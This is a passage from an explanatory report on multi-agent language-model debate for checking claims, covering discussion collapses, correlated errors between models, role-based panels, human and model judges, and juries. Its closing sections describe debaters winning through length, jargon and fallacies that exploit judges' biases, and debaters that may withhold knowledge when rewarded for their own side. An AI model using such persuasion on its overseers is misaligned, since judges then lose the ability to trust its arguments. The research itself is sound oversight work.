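A follow-up experiment supports this. Some copies discussed the question as before, while others reread only their own previous answer and revised it privately. Across 12 settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when ties counted as wrong. When ties earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of the gain from discussion therefore came from the copies agreeing on a single answer, which is less valuable when the task is to decide whether a source supports a claim.

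Models that reason at length before answering also have both problems. When the model gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium reasoning effort, collapses fell from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49, with 2,000 questions at each setting.

Most collapses (58.9%) began in the first round of discussion, so stopping sooner would not have avoided them. Another 18.6% began in the second round and 22.5% in the third. Early disagreement was a warning of collapse, but it also preceded many corrections. In a set of debates especially prone to collapse, a rule that restored the original answer whenever the majority changed in the first round prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections.

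These counts suggest a simple test of whether discussion is worth having. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong at the start, *r* the share of those that discussion corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *d*,

which is positive only if *e* is greater than *d* / (*d* + *r*). For GLM-4.6, *r* was 5/48, or 10.4%, and *d* was 6/152, or 3.9%. Discussion would have helped only if more than 27% of the first answers had been wrong, and only 24% were. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort the threshold was about 16%, and about 26% of the first majorities were wrong, so discussion helped.

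The same arithmetic supports debating only disputed claims. In a report where 5% of claims lack support, debating every claim would do more harm than good at either model's rates. The unsupported share should be much higher among claims that a critic has challenged. Both models' rates come from exam questions answered without documents, so the rates for claim checking may differ a good deal.

### When one debater disagrees with the rest

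Discussion sometimes ends with one debater still disagreeing with the others. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that debater is right. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions independently, then discussed them for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 (25.5%) of these. Always siding with the minority would therefore be a bad policy, but the minority is right too often to assume that it is wrong.

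He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to recognize from the transcript when the minority was right. It used 22 features, such as whether the minority had kept its position or introduced new arguments, and whether members of the majority had switched sides without giving a reason. The most informative features were how often debaters had endorsed the reasoning on each side. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, overturned 164 and was right about only 70.

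The program did best on school mathematics, where it overturned 11 majorities and was right each time. A debater who points out a specific arithmetic error leaves clear evidence in the transcript. On commonsense questions, the program was right three times and wrong twice. In some of its mistakes, a wrong minority had also held firm and offered arguments that looked independent. In six of the nine mistakes, the minority was GPT-4o mini, which had been instructed to resist conformity, so it may have persisted more because of its role than because of its evidence.

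The overall gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions using the same predictions on which they reported the result. With a single cut-off for all the questions, also chosen in hindsight, the gain was 1.1 points. The results still suggest that a lone objection deserves attention when it identifies a particular error, and that persistence alone is a weak reason to accept it.

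### What would justify another round

The best reason for another round is to check something new that a model has added. In the solar panel example, the first model might respond to the challenge by citing a register of grid connections. The second model then needs a turn to check whether the register counts households. A narrowed claim needs a new check for the same reason. The defender should also get another round to answer a specific objection, because removing the claim before then would assume the critic is always right.

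Continued disagreement doesn't by itself justify another round. Debaters can repeat themselves with growing confidence, and *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round arguments usually added little to the first. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system in which two different models debate, ends the exchange when the models keep swapping answers with each other or when neither changes its answer. A program can detect both patterns from the answers alone, but a deadlock over a claim may still be worth another turn if one side has produced a document that the other hasn't addressed.

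Debates still need a limit on the number of rounds, because a debater can always produce another argument. *When Order Matters* used four rounds, which may be more than some panels need, since the panels Zhao and colleagues tested gained almost nothing after the second. A challenge, a reply and one check of any new material will often be enough for a claim that cites a single passage, but a claim that depends on several sources may need a longer debate.

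## When agreement between different models is evidence

More rounds can't expose an error that every debater shares. If both models in the solar panel example had mistaken the survey's count of building permits for a share of households, neither would have objected, and the 34% figure would have stood. When several models accept a claim, their agreement is evidence of support only to the extent that they would not all have made the same mistake.

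### Four ways in which debaters can differ

Debaters can differ in their roles, models, training data and evidence. A role is an instruction, such as to attack or defend a claim, so copies of one model can play different roles. Different models have different parameters and often different designs. If their training data differ too, they may have learned different facts and misconceptions. Debaters with different evidence receive different documents during the debate, whether or not they run on the same model.

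A mixed panel uses different models by definition, but their training data differs only in part, because developers all train on large portions of the public internet. The models have different roles or evidence only if the designer assigns them, which the designer can also do for copies of a single model.

Changing the instructions and changing the model help with different kinds of error. A copy of the same model told to be skeptical might reread the survey more carefully, and another model might not share the first one's misreading. Catching a misprint in the survey still requires other evidence.

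### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that three models each miss 30% of the flaws in a set of claims. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flaw 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. In practice some flaws are hard for every model, so errors tend to coincide. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each flaw its own probability of going unnoticed, which varies from flaw to flaw according to a beta distribution. If the average miss rate is *μ* and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*, the distribution has the parameters

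*a* = *μ*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *b* = (1 − *μ*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*,

and the probability that all three models miss a flaw is

*a*(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)(*a* + *b* + 2)].

With *μ* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.7. The probability is then (0.3 × 1.3 × 2.3) / (1 × 2 × 3), or about 15%, more than five times the figure for independent errors. The gap widens as the panel grows:

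| Models | All miss the flaw, independent errors | All miss the flaw, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.6% |

Suppose 70 of 100 claims have adequate support and, for simplicity, that the models never object to them. One model would let 9 of the 30 unsupported claims through. Three models with independent errors would let through fewer than one claim. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would let through four or five, about half as many as one model alone.

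Statisticians also express correlation as an effective number of independent checks, which is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) for *n* checks with correlation *ρ*. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. Judges have the same problem, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

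The 15% figure depends on the beta-binomial model as well as on the correlation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more fail together, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere from 9% to 19.5%. A common alternative is the Gaussian copula, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses to represent errors as a factor common to all the models plus separate noise for each. When Chen fitted a copula of this kind to 67 language models from 21 developers, it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of a set of mathematics problems, but they all failed on 5.2% (17 of 330). The count is small, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can make a large panel look safer than it is.

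### One model in three roles

*More Debate, Same Evidence* tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that differed only in their roles. All three read the same claim and evidence. A skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. Each agent gave an independent verdict, read the others' arguments and then gave a second verdict. Under a fixed rule, the majority verdict stood, and the skeptic could veto a claim only if there was no majority.

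The test covered all six speaking orders on 1,950 examples from six benchmarks. Half of the examples were supported. The table compares the panel with a single model.

| Benchmark | Task | Single model | Panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims after subtle edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four joined claims that must all hold | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
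| RAGTruth | Answers written from retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | Detailed Wikipedia claims | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are larger than chance would explain, while the other three differences could be due to chance. The gain on Composed means little in practice, because the panel recognized only 3.8% of the supported examples and a program that called every example unsupported would score 50%.

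These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single model was GPT-5 mini and the panel ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini in the comparison, the reported difference changed from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth. A fair test would compare the panel with one GPT-5.5 Chat agent that had the same evidence.

The measurements within the panel don't have this problem, and they suggest that the agents mostly became stricter or more lenient without finding anything new. One measure was novelty, the distance in meaning between a second-round argument and everything the agent could read from the first round. The median was 0.068, where 0 means no new content, though 5% of arguments scored above 0.347. Changed verdicts weren't reliably improvements either. When the panel and the single model disagreed, the panel was right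 54.3% of the time on RAGTruth but only 29.6% on WiCE.

The agents' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with the same agent's first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

Speaking order also affected the result. The panel tended to shift toward the first speaker's role, so starting with the skeptic led to more verdicts of "unsupported". Accuracy varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points between orders on five benchmarks and by 8.0 points on SciFact, from 73.2% to 81.2%. Reversing the order on a sample of claims would take little compute and would show whether their verdicts depend on it.

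A further experiment tested whether poor wording in the agents' instructions was to blame, comparing seven alternatives with the original on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, mainly by telling the skeptic to give a verdict where it had previously abstained. But the panel misjudged 49 of the 120 examples under every version, and 40 of those were supported claims that it rejected. The advocate's and the domain expert's errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic was more independent on some benchmarks, and its errors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the advocate's on WiCE, but the other two agents could outvote it.

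The study didn't test a second model or new evidence on the 49 examples, so it can't show that either would have helped. Another possible cause is the voting rule, which never changed.

Other attempts to get variety from instructions have done no better. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave copies of small models different personas, such as a Zen master. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three sets of questions. More varied personas recovered some of the loss but didn't make the copies' first answers disagree any more often.

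### What copies of one model can learn from each other

A theoretical result helps explain why roles add so little. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) represents each model's knowledge as a subspace, like a flat plane inside a space with many dimensions. One direction in the larger space represents what makes an answer good. The more of that direction a model's subspace captures, the better the model's best possible answer.

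Let *K* be the best score that the stronger debater could reach alone, and *η* the value of what the other debater knows and the stronger one doesn't. If debate pools their knowledge, the best score they can reach together is √(*K*² + *η*²), by Pythagoras' theorem. The advantage of debate is therefore

Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

With *K* = 0.8, an *η* of 0.1 adds only 0.006 to the score, an *η* of 0.3 adds 0.054, and an *η* of 0.6 adds 0.2. Small differences in knowledge add very little, and the gain grows faster than the difference. Copies of one model have an *η* of zero and therefore no advantage, so in this theory a model that criticizes its own answer can do as well as two copies in debate.

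The result depends on strong assumptions. The quality of an answer must be a linear function of its position in the space, the judge must score answers perfectly, and both debaters must play as well as possible. Young also assumes that debate gives access to everything either model knows, but real debaters may fall short of this and may even have a reason to withhold knowledge. In one of Young's examples, a good answer needs knowledge from both models, but each gets a bonus for arguing its own side. If the bonus is larger than the gain from combining their knowledge, they stop cooperating and the advantage disappears.

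The zero for copies therefore applies to ideal play before a perfect judge. In practice, one copy may catch another's random error. A critic can also help a judge weaker than the debaters, as it did in most of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, where one model played both sides. Copies can also read different documents, which gives them different knowledge during the debate, although Young's theory is about differences from training.

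*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that copies of the same model gained little from ordinary discussion. It compared ten copies of a small model that read one another's answers with ten that each revised its own answer alone. Across three models and two sets of difficult questions, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and accuracy was equal or lower.

Different models can still agree on a false claim if they learned the same mistake. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more debaters share a misconception. They also say that adding models is unlikely to help, because so much of their training data overlaps.

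### How similar different developers' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap by counting how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

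Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, and also when either model was more accurate. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones. This is a particular problem for debate, because two models that give the same wrong answer have no disagreement to debate.

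Some of the highest correlations should be interpreted with care. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

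Other studies compare pairs of models from the same family (related models from one developer) with pairs from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same statements and took each verdict from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images.

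| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, general questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Choosing models from another family lowered the correlation every time, but most of it remained. In the beta-binomial example, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would reduce the share of flaws that all three models miss from 15.8% to 13.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.53 but using models that each miss 20% of flaws instead of 30% would reduce that share to 9.4%.

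Gorbett and colleagues found the same thing in their data. The probability that two models both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from correlation. In the families with more than one model, pairing across families lowered the second term from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the first rose slightly. Pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of probe, both figures were 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it matters much more which two models a designer picks than whether they come from different developers.

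On one set of questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. At these correlations, if each model misses 30% of flaws, three copies of one model would all miss about 24% of flaws, and three different models would all miss about 13%.

Shared errors often have an identifiable cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which every model in a panel gave the same answer and was marked wrong against the answer key. In two cases the panel was right and the grading was wrong. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as reporting an energy change per mole. A debate would not expose such a convention either, unless someone questioned it.

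Judgments about meaning show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. Their agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who saw only the agreement between models might have thought the labels were reliable.

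The form of the question also matters. Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. Judging a claim "supported" or "unsupported" is closer to answering with options, while explaining what is wrong with it is closer to answering without them.

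### Mixed panels compared with panels of copies

In direct comparisons, a mixed panel usually scores between its members. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed panels of small models scored between the worst and the best panels made up of copies of one model. In Estornell and Liu's experiments, the outcome depended on how unequal the members were. On yes-or-no questions, six copies of GPT-3.5 debating each other scored 84%, six copies of Mistral scored 82%, and three of each scored 83%. On arithmetic, the same groups scored 88%, 19% and 56%.

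Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having a weaker member. They recorded the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. These are the results on general knowledge questions, where GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6% and Mistral 7B 34.0%:

| Panel | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
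| Three GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| Three Llama | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |

Adding Mistral to two copies of Llama lowered the first vote's score, and discussion then lowered it by another 8.2 points. The panel with one of each model gained 5.6 points from discussion but still finished 19 points below GPT-4o mini alone. Changes of about 2 points could be due to chance, since each test used 100 questions, repeated five times.

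A weaker member can make a panel less accurate because the others may adopt its errors and because it may fail to recognize a better argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), two stronger models abandoned a wrong majority in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while a weaker one did so in only 3.6%. A panel may also score lower than its best member does alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best debate between different models reached 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

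Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 80 teams of three different models. They had each team debate for three rounds and compared its result with a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Accuracy depended mainly on the members' ability, ranging from 93.7% for teams of three strong models to 75.6% for teams of three weak ones. With debate, some weak teams beat their best member by 10 points or more, but voting produced even larger gains in those cases.

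Debate between different models did correct some errors. When the initial majority answer was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Part of the difference may come from stronger models correcting weaker ones, and a designer could get that benefit by using only the stronger model.

### The case for and against mixing

The best argument for mixing models is that copies of one model repeat one another's errors far more often than different models do. A different model is therefore more likely than a copy to object to an unsupported claim, and a debate needs an objection to start. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how the answers were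 divided. On mathematics, it was smaller and possibly due to chance.

Mixing different models often means including a weaker one, which is the main argument against it. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality and found that, on the harder questions, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. Mixing also doesn't justify debate, since Ferreira and colleagues got slightly better results from the same models by voting.

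That last objection is weaker for claim checking. Most of these experiments used questions with short answers and no documents, so a vote could replace a discussion, but voting can't produce a better citation or a narrower claim. A weaker model may also do less harm as a critic than as a voter, because the other models can check a specific objection against the source and dismiss it, though none of these experiments tested this.

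On balance, mixing models from different developers is worthwhile when several of similar strength are available. If one model is much better than the rest, a second copy of it with access to different documents is probably a better opponent than a weaker model from another developer. Models in a mixed panel should also give their first verdicts independently. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that models from five families produced less varied ideas after debate than when each worked alone.

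A designer can also test how independent a panel is, and one method needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

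The other method is to have each model judge claims whose status is known, and count how often all the models are wrong about the same claim. This measures shared failures directly, but it needs a large sample. Chen found no shared failures in 130 multiple-choice questions, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%.

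## Who decides whether a challenge succeeded

In the solar panel example, the first model withdrew its figure, so nobody had to rule on the objection. If the defender doesn't withdraw its claim, a person, a model or a rule has to determine whether the challenge succeeded. The debate is only useful if that judge can tell a sound challenge from an unsound one.

The judge needs to be fairly accurate, because most challenges may be unsound. In the earlier example of a text with 1,000 claims, a critic raised 40 sound objections and 95 false alarms. A judge who rules correctly on 80% of each kind would remove 32 unsupported claims and 19 supported ones. A judge who rules correctly on 60% would remove 24 unsupported claims and 38 supported ones. The judge has to rule correctly on about 70% of each kind just to remove as many unsupported claims as supported ones.

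In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that standard, a design fails on any question where a false answer persuades the judge more than the true one.

### Outside checks, fixed rules and agreement

A program can settle some disputes without a judge by looking up a quotation, running code or verifying a formal proof, and the debaters' eloquence doesn't affect the result. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the source exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story, and the judge could not have known because they had not read the real one.

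Outside checks are narrow. A matching quotation shows that the words are in the source, but not that they support the claim. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the sentence in the text.

A fixed rule, such as the voting rule in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, combines the debaters' verdicts without taking their arguments into account. Anyone can reproduce the decision from the verdicts alone. But if only the skeptic in that paper's three-agent panel finds the one sentence that refutes a claim, the other two agents outvote it.

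The debaters can also settle the matter by agreeing, which makes the result hard to check. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of model panels that judge whether computer code is correct, one round of debate erases the disagreement on which verification depends. The study examined replacing one vote with the result of running the code. If five models favour a faulty program by three to two, replacing a favourable vote with a failed test reverses the majority. If discussion has already made the vote unanimous, the same replacement leaves it at four to one, and the faulty program passes. Early disagreement also shows which claims most need an outside check, and that information is lost if the panel discusses them first. When a test is reliable, its result should override the vote instead of counting as one vote.

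Giovannelli and Kent give the decision to a separate adjudicator because models left to themselves tend to agree too early. The adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see the debaters' personas. It can also leave an exchange unresolved, whereas the judges in most of the experiments below had to choose one of two answers even when they had no idea which was right.

### Judges who could not read the source

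Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Khan and colleagues got much better results two years later with three rounds of debate and verified quotations. In the later study, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only they had read.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
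|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

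These judges started with accuracy close to chance, and the debaters could give them facts they had no other way to learn. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found much less benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that work, debate in this setting did little better than asking the judge directly, and could do worse if the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

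### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or concentrated on exploratory research. Each judge chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

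The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, so people who guessed again would also have improved on average. The final score isn't clearly better than guessing either, since 92 coin flips would land at least that far from an even split about one time in six. In another group, 127 people read debates before discussing them and improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but about 61% of the two groups' combined final answers were right, which is unlikely to be luck.

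People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. A system with human judges could therefore accept confident verdicts and mark the other claims as disputed.

### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, with mixed results:

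| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. The model also declined after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

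The study's title refers to improvement, not accuracy. All the larger models were more accurate than the people, both before and after the debates. Their training probably covered many of the facts, so a debate could add little and might lead them to a wrong verdict. GPT-5.2 is a better judge than a member of the public for someone who only wants the right verdict on questions like these. The result is more worrying for questions that a model judge can't answer alone, because it would need the debate for those.

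Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a true or false general belief, such as the false belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate rarely overcame false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept the false belief may therefore have been following its instructions rather than failing to recognize a good argument.

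Elasky and colleagues' comparison of model pairings suggested that a judge also has to check a critic's statement, not just summarize it. They cite a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill between the stronger and weaker systems. But every method did worse as that gap widened.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

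In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the participant judging it could question them.

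People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% for people with mainstream views but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% for skeptics. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

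Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which people heard from a single adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

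The study's design favours debate because the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before each session was only slightly higher, so their practice and selection probably don't explain the whole difference between debate and consultancy, but may explain part of it.

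Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. With no special instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as people. It was right 77.3% of the time when it received a persona based on one of the human participants, with an age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the persona.

Model judges with assigned beliefs did much worse in the study by Carro and colleagues, where most finished between 50% and 61%. One likely reason is that Carro and colleagues chose false beliefs that implied the false answer, so half of their judges started out almost always wrong. With the COVID-19 personas, the model could rely more on its own knowledge, because someone who believes that masks work can still be unsure whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that the two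 studies differed in how far the assigned beliefs overrode what the model had learned in training.

The evidence also differed. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters web pages to cite. They found accurate pages much easier to collect than misleading ones, so the side defending the truth probably had better material. Neither explanation accounts for why GPT-4o was more accurate with personas than without them, and the reason remains unclear.

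Only models judged the climate claims. A correct consultant raised the judges' accuracy and an incorrect one lowered it sharply, while debate changed it less in either direction. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

### Juries

A jury might cancel out the mistakes of individual judges. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) proposed juries as a defence against debaters who learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury.

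With human judges, voting worked better than discussion. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into 72 group decisions. A plain majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. The two methods differed by only two decisions out of 72 after the debates, so there is little reason to prefer either. Discussion did not improve accuracy among the 127 people who met in small groups after reading a debate. They were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

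Discussion did more harm among copies of one model. Carro and colleagues built three-member panels from Claude Sonnet 4 and gave the majority of each panel either a true or a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had been right, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Mixed panels, whose members came from a pool of five models, behaved differently. These are the shares of judges in the minority who changed their answer during discussion when no consensus was required:

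| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When the judges were copies of the same model, a judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. In panels of different models, the reverse was true, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in those with seven judges. These mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the methods.

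For claim checking, this suggests collecting each judge's verdict before the judges talk to each other. Discussion among different models might still help, but the earlier verdicts would need to stay on record in case it doesn't.

### Persuasion that has nothing to do with evidence

A judge may find an argument convincing even after an opponent points out that it is padded or illogical. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and could not invent new ones.

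The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. Some rewrites were longer, some used technical-sounding language, some contained logical fallacies, and some relied on an early framing of the case. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

Liu and colleagues define the effect of a strategy as

Δ = ½ [*P*(A wins when A uses it) − *P*(A wins when B uses it)].

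Averaged over the four strategies, Δ was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a strategy from one side to the other therefore changed each side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for individual strategies ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, so the study can't show which strategy works best.

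Ordinary padding and jargon probably have less effect than Liu and colleagues' rewritten debates, because they kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap could reflect an advantage for the first speaker or a difference in difficulty between the stories. There were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others.

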